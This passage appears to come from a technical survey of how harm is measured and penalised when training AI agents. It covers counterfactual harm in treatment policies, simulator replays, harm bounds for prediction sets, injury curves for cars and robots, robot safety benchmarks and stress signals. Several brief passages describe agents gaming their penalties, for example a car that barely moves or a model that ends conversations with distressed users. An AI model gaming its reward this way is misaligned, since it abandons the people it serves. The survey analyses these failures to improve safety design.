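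The paper's main application uses data on 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, measured monthly for 60 months, with four possible drug combinations, one of them the reference. A policy trained without the penalty reached an average outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 0.268. With a penalty weight of 5 and the correlation ρ set to 0, the harm rate fell 70% to 0.081 and the average outcome fell 16% to 5.11. With the same penalty weight, the harm rate was 0.109 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.113 at ρ = 1.

 

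These harm figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the model that supplied the penalty during training also scored the result. The scoring method also reweights individual months in which the recorded treatment matched the new policy's choice, so it ignores how the policy would change patients' later health. The harm rates of the three comparison policies stay exactly the same across all three correlations, although changing ρ in the formula should normally change them. The table is therefore poor evidence that the improvement holds regardless of the true correlation.

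The paper's simulations set ρ to 1, which avoids the problem. When the standard deviations are also equal, the formula implies that an action harms either everyone in a given state or nobody, and averages alone would show which. The simulations are more useful as a warning about large penalties. In the linear simulation, raising the penalty weight from 0.5 to 0.9 left average harm at 0.043 but reduced the outcome from 1.71 to 0.98, well below the 1.55 that random actions achieved.

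Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, question whether it makes sense to count harm this way when outcomes depend on luck. A player must choose between a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. If the outcomes are independent, switching to the safer gun saves the player in 6 cases out of 42 and kills him in 5. A rule that counts a death caused as twice as bad as a death prevented tells him to keep the more dangerous gun, which is absurd.

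Gelman and Mikhaeil contrast the guns with two snakebite antidotes that fail in people with different genetic conditions, one affecting 1/6 of the population and the other 1/7. The death rates match those of the guns, but switching antidotes kills particular people whom the old one would have saved, so some reluctance is understandable. They suggest averaging each person's outcomes over chance before giving harm extra weight. Switching to the safer gun then raises everyone's chance of survival and counts as harming nobody.

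In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) defend the original rule. They prove that it is coherent if preferences cover everything that could have happened to a person, not only what did happen. They also argue that the proposed remedy is ambiguous and, under mild conditions, removes the extra weight on harm altogether. But their defence doesn't make harm easier to estimate. Trial data can determine an expected utility only if the utility is additive, meaning that it scores each possible outcome separately and sums the scores. A harm penalty isn't additive, because it depends on both outcomes together.

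The distinction between luck and lasting traits still seems useful for choosing ρ. A resident's poor balance would affect her whether the medicine robot drove fast or slowly, which makes her two outcomes more alike, whereas a random sensor glitch on one trip would affect only that trip's outcome.

### Replaying the same events

In a simulator, a designer can go back and try the alternative. Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, use this to train simulated vehicles. Their method needs a default policy that is reasonably safe, such as braking hard, and a simulator that calculates each new state from the old state, the action and some random noise. It works as follows:

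1. The learning agent drives for a while, and the simulator records the states it visits and the noise at each step.
2. From each visited state, the simulator runs the default policy for four or five steps with the same noise.
3. A learned function estimates the worst safety violation the default policy would go on to commit after those steps.
4. The harm is the amount by which the agent's worst violation exceeds the default policy's, or zero if it doesn't.
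5. Training raises the penalty weight automatically for as long as the agent causes harm (the method of Lagrange multipliers).

If a vehicle starts out sliding towards a wall, it will crash whatever the agent does. An ordinary constraint penalises the crash anyway, and the penalty weight keeps rising because no policy can satisfy the constraint. Vaskov and colleagues use the comparison to penalise only the damage the agent adds.

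They tested one version that penalises the amount of harm and another that penalises its probability. In one task, a rover drove round a U-shaped corridor with uncertain road friction. In the other, a truck parked a trailer. The table compares both versions with a constraint on average violations at each state and with one that only requires the agent to violate the limits no more often overall than the default policy:

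| What the constraint limits | Rover: caused harm | Rover: reached goal safely | Trailer: caused harm | Trailer: reached goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall frequency of violations | 4% | 97% | 19% | 92% |
| Average violation at each state | 5% | 97% | 14% | 90% |
| Amount of harm | 5% | 96% | 11% | 93% |
| Probability of harm | 2% | 99% | 17% | 93% |

The best version depended on the task. With the trailer, avoiding all harm sometimes required braking at exactly the maximum rate, which a policy with some randomness in its actions rarely does. Penalising the probability of harm treats a tiny shortfall in braking like a serious crash, so the agent gains little by braking almost hard enough. Neither version reached the target of zero harm. The replays and extra learned functions added 5% to training time for the rover and 25% for the trailer, though a slower simulator or longer replays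 would add more.

The main weakness of estimating harm with a simulator is that it can predict the probability of every outcome correctly and still give the wrong answer about harm. *Same Predictions, Different Harms* (Qi and Xiong, 2026) gives an example in which each of two treatments leaves patients in one of three health states with equal probability, and half the patients in each state then have a bad outcome. One simulator flips a single coin for each patient and uses the result in every state, so switching treatments never changes the outcome and the harm is zero. Another simulator gives each patient a separate result for each state, never the same in all three, and makes the two treatments lead to different states. In this simulator, one treatment harms a third of patients relative to the other. Both simulators match any trial perfectly, and replaying the same random numbers under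 the other treatment only reproduces the programmer's assumptions about how each patient's possible outcomes are related.

This is less worrying for the rover, because road friction stays the same whether or not the rover brakes, than for patients, whose "noise" stands for unmeasured biology. People who react to the agent also make harm difficult to estimate. If the medicine robot's designers replay a resident's recorded steps while the robot drives slowly, they assume she would have walked the same way, but she may have stepped aside only because the fast robot startled her. Vaskov and colleagues tested only single-agent environments.

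### Controlling an upper bound

A more cautious approach is to accept that harm is uncertain and limit the largest amount of harm consistent with the data. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) does this for software that helps people classify images. The software narrows the list of possible labels, and the person must choose from those that remain. It causes harm when someone gets an answer wrong that they would have gotten right without it.

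Some of this harm is easy to count without deploying the software. If a person labels an image correctly on her own and the set leaves out the correct label, the software would have forced her into a mistake. The harder case is when the set contains the correct label but distracts her from it. Straitouri and colleagues offer two assumptions about this:

- Removing wrong labels never turns a person's right answer into a wrong one. The harm is then exactly the share of cases in which she was right alone and the set excludes the correct label. No experiment can verify this assumption, because it concerns the same person answering the same question twice under identical conditions.
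- Removing wrong labels never lowers the average success rate on an image. Experiments can check this, but it gives only a range. Among cases where the set contains the correct label, the software must help at least as many people as it harms, and it can only help people who were wrong alone. The upper bound therefore adds every case in which a person was wrong alone and the set contains the correct label.

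Suppose people working alone label 770 of 1,000 images correctly and 230 incorrectly. The sets exclude the correct label for 10 of the 770 and include it for 200 of the 230. The harm is 1% under the stronger assumption and could be anywhere from 1% to 21% under the weaker one.

The method then chooses how much to narrow the sets, using a sample of past cases. Under the stronger assumption, it counts the harmful cases in the sample, adds one in case the next case is harmful, and requires

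(harmful cases + 1) / (cases in the sample + 1) ≤ the chosen limit

This keeps expected harm on a new case below the limit if new cases resemble the sample. A 1% limit therefore requires at least 99 past cases, even if none is harmful. Under the weaker assumption, the method splits the limit between the two parts of the upper bound and controls each separately.

Straitouri and colleagues tested this on noisy photographs with 16 possible labels. They used 32,431 answers from 145 people working alone and 194,407 answers from 2,751 people choosing from restricted sets. The method usually kept harm below the limit, but every system that narrowed the choices caused some harm. With a 1% limit, the most accurate systems were too harmful to use. These results rely on the untestable assumption, and the range under the testable one is often wide. The guarantee also covers only average harm, so the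 harm could fall mostly on one group of people.

The image software makes one decision at a time, and its designers know exactly which choices it takes away. A treatment policy has neither advantage, but its designers could penalise the upper bound from Kallus's formula. Without patient features, that bound is 20% for both treatments. With a penalty weight of λ, both score 0.8 − 0.2λ, so the agent can't distinguish them and prefers no treatment once λ exceeds 1.5. The agent would then withhold treatment 1 from patients whom that treatment could save, even though it harms nobody.

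Better features would help only if they are related in the right way to both the treated and untreated outcomes. Testing patients for resistance to treatment 1 leaves the upper bound on its harm at 20%, because resistant patients survive half the time with or without it. Testing whether patients are robust enough to survive untreated lowers the bound to zero.

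## Measuring and predicting physical injury

The two-treatment example has only two outcomes, survival and death. A robot or a car can also leave someone with a bruise, a broken hip or a permanent disability, so its harm predictor has to estimate both how often people will be hurt and how badly. Physical injury is probably the easiest harm to predict, because much of it depends on mechanics and because police, hospitals and crash investigators have recorded it for decades.

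### From speed to risk

An injury curve is a function, fitted to past accidents or experiments, that turns a physical quantity such as impact speed or force into a probability of injury. Porav and Newman (2019), in *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision*, built two such curves into the penalty for a simulated car. The first comes from Rosén and Sander, who studied 2,127 pedestrians in German road accidents between 1999 and 2007. It estimates the probability that a car kills the pedestrian it hits:

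probability of death = 1 / (1 + exp(6.9 − 0.09v))

where v is the speed at impact in km/h. At 30 km/h, the exponent is 4.2 and exp(4.2) is about 67, so the risk is 1 in 68, or 1.5%. It rises to 8% at 50 km/h and 57% at 80 km/h.

For people inside a car, the usual input is delta-v, the change in the car's velocity during the crash. Joksch's rule of thumb estimates an occupant's probability of death as (delta-v / 71)⁴, with delta-v in miles per hour. This gives about 4% for a change of 50 km/h and 24% for 80 km/h.

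An injury curve gives the risk once a collision happens, so the agent multiplies that risk by the probability of colliding. Suppose a car has a 1% chance of hitting a pedestrian at 50 km/h. The predicted risk of death is 0.01 × 8.3%, or about 1 in 1,200. If the car slows to 30 km/h and the chance of a collision stays the same, the risk falls to about 1 in 6,800. A predictor that estimated only the chance of a collision would assign both speeds the same risk.

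### Counting people or weighing injuries

Porav and Newman tested whether this extra detail changes what a car learns. They trained two policies to brake and steer in the last moments before a likely collision. One policy lost a point for each pedestrian or car occupant involved in a collision, while the other lost a fraction of a point equal to that person's probability of death according to the two curves. Neither policy received a reward for progress along the road, so the penalty was the whole objective.

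Each training scenario began between 0.25 and 1.5 seconds before impact, at a speed of up to 30 m/s (108 km/h), with up to ten other cars and ten other pedestrians nearby. The policies received simplified camera images that labelled each pixel as road, pedestrian, vehicle and so on, along with a learned prediction of the next image. Other road users never braked or swerved to save themselves. Porav and Newman then ran both policies, and a baseline that only braked in a straight line, through the same fixed set of test scenarios. These are the average risks with half a second to impact:

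| Speed | Person at risk | Braking only | Trained by counting people | Trained on injury curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | Pedestrian | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 20 m/s | Pedestrian | 5.4% | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| 30 m/s | Pedestrian | 6.1% | 2.9% | 3.5% |
| 20 m/s | Car occupant | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.001% |
| 30 m/s | Car occupant | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.7% |

The injury-curve penalty did better at 10 and 20 m/s, and the counting penalty did better at 30 m/s. At 20 m/s, the counting policy protected pedestrians but left car occupants slightly worse off than plain braking did, and the same happened with 0.75 or 1 second to impact. With 1.5 seconds to impact, plain braking kept the pedestrian's risk at zero, so the choice of penalty mattered only in very late emergencies.

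The reversal at 30 m/s may be chance. After half a second of maximum braking, the car is still moving at about 25 m/s, a speed at which the pedestrian curve gives a 77% risk of death. An average of 3% must therefore come from a small share of the test runs, and a few more or fewer collisions could change which policy looks better. Porav and Newman give no margins of error.

The comparison also favours the second policy because the same injury curves were used to train it and to calculate the scores. The experiment is still good evidence that the form of the penalty changes who gets hurt, but it is weaker evidence that using injury curves makes cars safer.

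### Deaths, serious injuries or any injury

Porav and Newman label their results "severe injury", although both curves estimate deaths. The difference matters a great deal in a penalty. A penalty based on the pedestrian curve would treat an impact at 80 km/h as 39 times as bad as one at 30 km/h. An agent with this penalty would hit 38 people at 30 km/h rather than one person at 80 km/h, even if many of the 38 broke bones. Counting every injury equally has the opposite problem, because it penalizes a bruise as much as a death.

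A common compromise is to predict the probability of serious injury. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, use the probability that a person's worst injury reaches grade 3 ("serious") or above on a standard medical scale. They chose this measure partly to avoid deciding whether death is worse than a lifelong disabling injury. As a result, it treats a broken leg and a death as equally bad if both are equally likely.

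Grading scales for robots use similar divisions. The top grade in *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in physical AI systems, covers both severe injury and death. The next grade down includes both milder injuries and material damage. This may be adequate for reporting incidents, but a penalty based directly on the grades could be the same for a cut hand as for a dented door.

A designer can avoid choosing a single threshold by predicting each level separately. *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) fits one model for pedestrians and another for cyclists, each of which gives probabilities of slight, serious and fatal injury. The harm measure could then be

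harm = a × P(slight) + b × P(serious) + c × P(fatal)

with weights a, b and c. Someone has to defend those weights, but a designer who uses a fatality curve has already set a and b to zero. The harder problem is data. People often don't report slight injuries, so the probabilities for them are likely to be too low.

### Who carries the risk

A penalty can reduce total injury by moving danger from one group to another. In a collision between a car and a pedestrian, the physics is very one-sided. Geisslinger and colleagues calculate the change in velocity for road user A, in a collision with B, as

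delta-v of A = mass of B / (mass of A + mass of B) × the relative speed of A and B

If a 1,500 kg car hits a standing 80 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the pedestrian's velocity changes by about 47 km/h and the car's by 2.5 km/h. A penalty that counts only injuries to the car's passengers therefore gives a driving agent almost no incentive to avoid the pedestrian.

Geisslinger and colleagues designed a planner that takes everyone's risk into account. It generates many possible paths, estimates the collision probability and harm to each road user along each path, and selects the path with the lowest cost. The harm estimates come from American crash records, with separate curves for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The cost of a path rises with

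- the average risk to everyone
- the differences between people's risks
- the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely

The planner gives less weight to risks to people who are responsible for the danger, such as a driver who breaks a traffic rule. It also rejects any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, unless every path does.

In 2,000 simulated scenarios, the researchers compared this planner with a selfish one that minimised only the car's own risk. The 100 highest risks for pedestrians and for cyclists were much lower than under the selfish planner, while the 100 highest for the car were similar or slightly higher. Total harm to other road users in the collisions that occurred was about the same under both planners, although there were few accidents to compare. Other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so the researchers left the responsibility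 rule out of the test.

Shifting some risk to the car seems fair, since its mass and speed create most of the danger. But Geisslinger and colleagues cite evidence that passengers have an incentive to choose cars that protect them at all costs, which gives manufacturers a reason to shift risk away from the car. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses the same type of harm curve for a learning agent, and records the risk to the vehicle separately from the risk the vehicle imposes on the other party. A designer can then see any shift between the two and limit the risk to pedestrians however much passengers gain.

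Geisslinger and colleagues leave age and sex out of their injury predictor, in line with ethics committees and the law in many countries. This prevents a car from steering towards whoever is sturdier. However, the car also predicts the same injury for a frail 85-year-old as for a 20-year-old, and may pass the older person too fast. The predictor could instead assume that everyone is fragile, which would protect frail people without ranking anyone but make the car drive more slowly.

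### When a robot touches a person

Robot accidents are recorded far less thoroughly than car crashes. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) searched a US government database of industrial accidents since 1984 for the word "robot" and found only 43 cases, 29 of them fatal, although over 2.4 million industrial robots were in use worldwide. The database probably misses most of the milder accidents, since it is unlikely that two in three robot accidents kill someone.

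Standards bodies therefore rely on experiments. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised its main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025. The revision added material from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work alongside people. That specification sets a maximum force and pressure for each part of the body. For lasting contact, it allows 140 newtons on a hand but only 65 on the face. The pressure limit is necessary because the same force does more damage on a smaller area.

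These limits reflect when blunt contact starts to hurt. Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, note that the limits are difficult to apply to objects with edges or points, such as a circuit board in a robot's gripper. Cutting volunteers would be unethical, so the researchers used pig feet, which resemble human hands. They mounted each foot on a pendulum that could swing freely, like an arm, and hit it with a second pendulum that stood in for the robot. The second pendulum had an effective mass of 3 to 9 kg, a speed of 0.25 to 2 m/s and one of three aluminium shapes at its tip.

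Across 720 impacts, they found 333 skin cuts and 19 deeper injuries to tendon or bone. The table gives the share of impacts that cut the skin when the robot's speed stays below a limit. Where there are two figures, the first is for a lighter arm and the second for a heavier one:

| Shape of the object | Up to 0.5 m/s | Up to 1 m/s | Up to 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedge | 0% | 0% / 8% | 20% / 32% |
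| Pointed corner | 0% / 17% | 25% / 32% | 54% / 63% |
| Thin sheet | 0% | 6% | 41% / 40% |

None of the impacts at up to 1 m/s injured tendon or bone. A robot could use such data to predict harm if it had measurements of its speed, its effective mass and the shape of what it holds. Identifying which part of the body is in the way would also help, because the parts of the foot that stand in for fingers were more easily injured than those that stand in for the back of the hand. Kirschner and colleagues estimate that distinguishing fingers from the back of the hand could let a robot move up to eight times faster, provided that marks on the skin are acceptable.

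A clamped limb is in much more danger than a free one because it can't move away. In the group's earlier experiments on clamped pig feet, impacts at 0.25 m/s easily cut the skin, and some broke bones completely. Free limbs withstood more than twice the mass and speed. Most earlier studies of clamped limbs used blunt objects, so designers have little data on the worst combination, a sharp object and a trapped hand. A predictor also has to detect that a limb is trapped, which may be difficult if the robot's arm blocks the camera.

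There is little injury data on children and older people, the groups most likely to encounter robots at home. Among the earlier studies that Kirschner and colleagues list, one estimates injuries to children from car accident data, and none is specifically about older people. Tests on pig feet can't supply the missing data because dead tissue doesn't bruise or feel pain, and pig skin varies from 1 to 6 mm in thickness, compared with about 2.3 mm on the back of a human hand.

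Contact data also omit what happens afterward. If the medicine robot nudges a resident at 0.3 m/s, it may leave no mark on her skin but still make her fall and break her hip. Under a force limit, this trip would count as safe.

### Teaching robots from hospital records

Many injuries don't involve a collision with the robot. A robot can hand hot coffee to a child or leave a wet floor unmarked without exceeding any force limit. Designers can't list every such danger, so several groups have tried to teach robots about them from records of how people get hurt.

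Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) introduced Google DeepMind's first ASIMOV benchmark in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. They started with 338,265 US emergency department cases from 2023, each with a short description, such as one of a woman who cut her finger while cleaning kitchen tongs. A language model turned these into everyday situations, each paired with actions that would make injury more or less likely. In one, a school custodian has just mopped a hallway and can either put up warning signs or leave without doing so. The training set contains about 2.3 million such actions, and models are asked to judge whether each one is undesirable.

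Its successor, ASIMOV-2.0, tests more detailed predictions. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) wrote 319 text scenarios from hospital records and had five people label each one. In September 2025, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic named the most likely type of injury 92% of the time. They were much worse at judging actions, with top scores of 74% for whether an action would raise or lower the risk and 66% for how severe the injury would be afterwards. A harm penalty depends on those two judgments because an agent has to compare its possible actions. The models also did worse on video than on text, by 40 percentage points for GPT-5.

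Jindal and colleagues also trained a robotics model to point only to objects that it could handle safely, given rules such as a 20 kg lifting limit. They first used supervised training on 200 examples, then reinforcement learning that penalised any answer pointing to a forbidden object. The trained model broke the rules less often than any other model they tested, with no significant loss of pointing accuracy. The result is encouraging, but most of the rules describe the robot's own limits, not injuries to people.

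A more basic limitation of hospital records as a source for harm penalties is that they contain only people who got hurt. Nobody records the far larger number who stood on a chair and got down safely, so the records can't supply the probability that standing on a chair ends in injury. The ASIMOV researchers also rebalanced the types of injury to cover rare ones better, which removes the real frequencies. A model can learn from this data that an action is dangerous and roughly how bad the result might be, but the designer needs another source for the probability of injury to set a meaningful penalty weight.

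A model trained on dangerous scenes may learn to flag any visible hazard, whatever the robot is about to do. Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) address this in *EMBGuard* by varying the action and the hazard separately. For example, watering a plant above a power strip is risky, but moving the strip away is safe, and so is watering the plant afterwards. The researchers trained two small models on 15,100 pairs of images and actions, covering seven types of risk drawn from hospital data and World Health Organization codes. On 329 real scenes, open models without this training, including one with 235 billion parameters, judged the risk correctly only about half the time. The trained models performed about as well as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with fewer false alarms. If their judgments were used as a penalty, each false alarm would train the robot to avoid a useful action.

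How safety is measured in training matters just as much. *ROBOSHACKLES* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generated videos of robots injuring people or creating hazards, because filming real events would be unethical. Training on these videos together with ordinary safe demonstrations cut one model's rate of unsafe actions in hazardous scenes from 98.9% to 9.7%. However, an action counted as safe only if the robot barely moved, so a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly, even though standing still is the wrong response when a pan is already on fire. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers a better target with six possible responses, including asking for clarification, carrying out the task with restrictions and calling a person.

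Video models that predict the results of a robot's actions are a poor substitute for injury records because they often leave out the accident. A robot that learned from their videos would have little reason to avoid the hazard. In *ICAT*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested six such models on 909 hazards drawn from accident reports and safety guidance. Several showed frozen food dropping into hot oil as ordinary cooking, without the violent splattering or fire that can follow. Even when the best model depicted the starting scene and the risky action correctly, it produced the right outcome at the right severity only 23.5% of the time, taking the best of eight attempts. Four of the six models never did so.

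*Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's newer robotics reasoning models beat the general-purpose Gemini 3.0 Flash at perceiving injury risks, by 6% on text and 10% on video. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands, recognises impossible tasks and asks for human help when it is unsure. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes how the accompanying model can also stop a humanoid robot when someone comes near and restart it once the area is clear. Stopping this way doesn't require an estimate of injury, so it is a useful backup when the estimate is wrong.

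Recognising a danger helps only if the robot reacts in time. In the ASIMOV-2.0 videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment when an injury could be prevented was off by about 0.75 seconds on average, and a robot moving at 1 m/s travels 75 cm in that time. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) notes that benchmarks now cover reaction times in simulation and video, but tests of the full delay on real robots are still missing.

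## Measuring and predicting stress and psychological harm

The medicine robot could frighten a resident by passing her, even without touching her, and an injury predictor would score that trip as harmless. To penalise the fright, the designers have to measure it, but most available signals measure something slightly different.

It helps to separate four states. Arousal is the body's preparation for action, such as a faster heartbeat, and it comes with excitement and exercise as well as fear. Discomfort is a mild wish for something to change, such as when a robot stands too close. Distress is suffering, such as panic or humiliation. Lasting harm continues after the situation that caused it has ended, such as when a resident becomes too anxious to leave her room. Sensors are best at detecting arousal, but a harm penalty is mainly meant to reduce distress and lasting harm.

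### What each signal measures

| Signal | What it records | What it can't settle alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse | Heart rate, the variation between beats, or the blood reaching the skin | Whether fear, effort or excitement caused the change |
| Skin conductance | Sweat, which makes skin conduct electricity better | The same, and warm rooms also cause sweating |
| Pupil size | Widening with arousal or mental effort | Whether the light changed |
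| Brain response to errors | A brief electrical response to an action that looks wrong | Whether the person minds |
| Face and body movement | Smiles, frowns, fidgeting, looking away | What a person feels but hides |
| Self-report | A person's own account of how she felt | What she has forgotten or won't admit |
| Text of a conversation | What someone writes about her state | Anything she leaves out |

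Researchers often combine a bodily signal with self-report. For example, *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots* (2024) recorded pupil size and questionnaire answers from 16 people near a robot that adapted its speed and distance to them. If a person's pupils widen but they report no strain, the designer has reason to doubt one of the measures.

### A driver's pulse as a reward

McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, trained a simulated car partly on a prediction of human stress. When people are startled or anxious, their bodies divert blood from the fingers and toes to the vital organs and muscles, so the pulse wave in a finger shrinks. In one recording, the wave began to shrink before the driver hit a wall. Unlike a collision penalty, this signal can arrive before a crash, and it also appears in near misses.

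Two men and two women each drove a simulated car through a maze for about 20 minutes with a pulse sensor on one finger. The researchers rescaled the size of the pulse wave in each recording to run from 0 (most stressed) to 1 (calmest). They trained a neural network on the first three quarters of each drive to predict this number from the car's camera view, and tested it on the rest.

The network's typical error was between 0.10 and 0.19, depending on the driver. This was better than random guessing, which is a weak baseline. If the random guesses were spread evenly between 0 and 1, always answering 0.5 would have given an error of about 0.18 for the first driver, slightly below the network's 0.19. The later experiments used this driver's network, although McDuff and Kapoor report similar results with the other drivers' networks.

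The prediction entered the reward as a weighted average:

reward = w × task reward + (1 − w) × predicted pulse size

The car had three tasks, which were to keep its speed up, get far from its starting point, or reach a goal. A collision ended the episode and cost 10 points. The car learned all three tasks faster from a mixture of the two rewards than from either alone. A w of about 0.25 worked well, but when w was close to 0, the car stayed safe by barely moving. Episodes also lasted longer with the mixture than with the task reward alone, which suggests that the car learned sooner to avoid collisions.

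The form of the reward probably contributed to this. Predicted pulse size is never negative, so the car earned reward for every step it survived, even if it went nowhere. A designer could instead subtract predicted stress, defined as 1 minus the pulse size. This would rank any two individual steps in the same order, but every step would reduce the total reward, so the car would have an incentive to end the episode early unless the crash penalty was large enough to prevent it.

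In another version, the reward came entirely from the pulse prediction in the first episode, and the prediction's share shrank to 1/N in episode N. Episodes lasted longer than with a fixed w of 0.25, so the prediction seems most useful before the car has learned much. McDuff and Kapoor also replaced the prediction with a simple function of the distance to the nearest wall. The pulse prediction did better on the speed task, perhaps because the network had also learned that turning in a tight space is stressful. This is decent evidence that human reactions contain useful information about danger, although a better handwritten formula might have done as well.

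However, the network predicts a driver's own response to danger, not the stress that the agent causes. The trained car carried no passengers, and nobody measured how its driving made anyone feel. A passenger can't brake or steer, so she may be frightened when a driver would be calm. A pedestrian's fright would affect the prediction only if drivers had reacted to similar scenes. To predict harm with this method, designers would need recordings from the people the agent might frighten.

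### Brain responses to a robot's mistakes

When people see something go wrong, electrodes on the scalp can pick up a response called an error-related potential. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) describes a dip in voltage 80 to 300 milliseconds after the event and a peak at 200 to 500 milliseconds. The response is automatic, so an observer can give feedback without pressing a button.

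The response indicates that a person thinks an action was wrong, which is different from being upset by it. A resident might show the response when a robot drops a spoon, even if she doesn't mind, but not when it distresses her by entering her bedroom every night, because she expects it to.

The signal is also hard to read. Akinola, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals*, had seven people watch a simulated robot drive towards a goal among obstacles, making one move every 1.5 seconds. They first trained a detector for each person, labelling a move as an error whenever it departed from the best route. The labels therefore came from a route planner rather than from the observers' own judgements. Each person then watched for another 25 minutes while a model used their brain signals to learn which moves they seemed to approve of. This model guided the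 robot's early exploration, and ordinary reinforcement learning gradually took over.

For five of the seven people, the detector was right 60% to 67% of the time, which was enough to help the robot learn. For the other two, it was right 56% and 57% of the time, and the method failed.

*Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025) used a similar signal to train a simulated robot arm to move a can past obstacles. The arm's reward included 1 minus the estimated probability that a person had perceived an error. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts. It reached 54% with a detailed handwritten reward, and never succeeded when the reward covered only task success and collisions. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) also reports faster learning, for a seven-jointed arm reaching around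 obstacles.

The brain signals used to train Kim's simulated arm were recorded in an earlier experiment, from 12 people who saw a real robot behave unexpectedly. The result shows that an agent can learn from a noisy error signal. Because nobody watched the simulated arm, the result can't show that the arm learned what makes people uneasy.

Tolerance of noise is also less reassuring for a harm penalty than for learning a task. Random detection errors tend to average out over many trials, but the detector may consistently fail for some people, as it did for two of the seven above. A penalty based on it would give those two people little protection. Poole and Lee suggest that brain signals of stress or frustration could serve as negative feedback over longer periods, but note that researchers have barely explored signals other than error responses.

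### Robots that adapt to the person beside them

Researchers can measure the stress that a robot causes by varying its behaviour while keeping the person and task the same. Lagomarsino, Lorenzini and colleagues (2024) did this in *PRO-MIND* with 24 volunteers who sorted objects for recycling alongside a robot arm. Each person worked with three settings in random order, including one where the arm moved as fast as possible and one where it moved as smoothly as possible.

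The third setting adapted to the person. Every 30 seconds, the system calculated her average time between heartbeats, which gets shorter under stress, and compared it with her earlier readings and resting value. The arm moved more slowly and smoothly when she seemed stressed and sped up when she relaxed. The system also used a camera to check for frantic movements, which slowed the arm, and for signs of distraction or mental effort, which made the arm keep further away.

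| Setting | Boxes per minute | Errors per box |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 2.17 | 0.27 |
| Smoothest | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| Adaptive | 1.64 | 0.02 |

Heart measurements showed the most stress in the fastest setting and similar, lower levels in the other two. Training a robot only to minimise this kind of stress would therefore not clearly favour the adaptive setting over the smoothest one. But people had good reasons to prefer the adaptive setting, because the smoothest one frustrated them and more than half called it unnecessarily slow.

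The robot followed rules that the researchers wrote, so this was not reinforcement learning. The adaptive setting also changed the arm's path, so it is hard to tell how much the heart monitoring contributed. At the average rates in the table, ten boxes took about 5 minutes in the fastest setting and 21 minutes in the smoothest. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a full shift, where stress can build up over hours.

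Some social robots learn from signals of stress. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2021) describes Brian 2.0, a robot that encouraged people as they played a memory card game. An earclip measured the player's heart rate. The robot classed players as stressed if their arousal was high and they weren't finding matching cards, and it counted an action as successful if the player moved to a stress-free state. It trained first on a simulated player built from ten people's data and then adapted to each real player.

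Including the state of the game is a sensible way to interpret arousal, since a racing pulse means something different when a player has just found a match. But this definition doesn't count a player who quietly gives up, with a slow pulse, as stressed.

Another robot in the survey, Robovie II, detected signs of discomfort without sensors on the body, using a person's shifts in position and the time she spent looking at the robot. It adjusted its distance, eye contact, speed and pauses to reduce these signs. Other robots learned from facial expressions, including one that told jokes and was rewarded for smiles and laughter. Such a reward mostly measures enjoyment, and a person who isn't laughing may still be content.

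### Distress in conversation

A language model usually has only the text of a conversation as evidence. Its designers need separate labels for at least three things: current distress, risk of self-harm, and emotional reliance, where someone depends on the model so heavily that it displaces other people or professional help. Distress may be obvious from a single message. Judging the risk of self-harm may require information about a plan the person mentioned last week. Reliance develops over weeks or months, and a cost model that scores one reply at a time would miss it because each conversation can look friendly and helpful.

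Detectors for rare states also produce many false alarms. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 involves a serious risk of self-harm, and a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of the others. Out of a million conversations, it correctly flags 900 and wrongly flags 9,990, so about 11 in 12 flags are false. This may be acceptable if a flag only adds a gentle question or a helpline number. But if each flag reduces the reward, most of the penalties fall on conversations where nobody was at risk, and the model could learn to avoid sad subjects altogether.

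Even a perfect detector of distress would not identify its cause. Many people are already in despair when they write to a language model. If the penalty applies to any conversation that contains distress, the model can reduce the penalty by ending those conversations quickly, which abandons the people who most need a good answer. A better label records whether the reply left the person worse off than a baseline would have, such as a careful reply to the same person in the same state. As with medical treatments, nobody observes both outcomes, so the label depends on someone's judgement of how the baseline reply would have affected the person.

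### When a stress reading misleads

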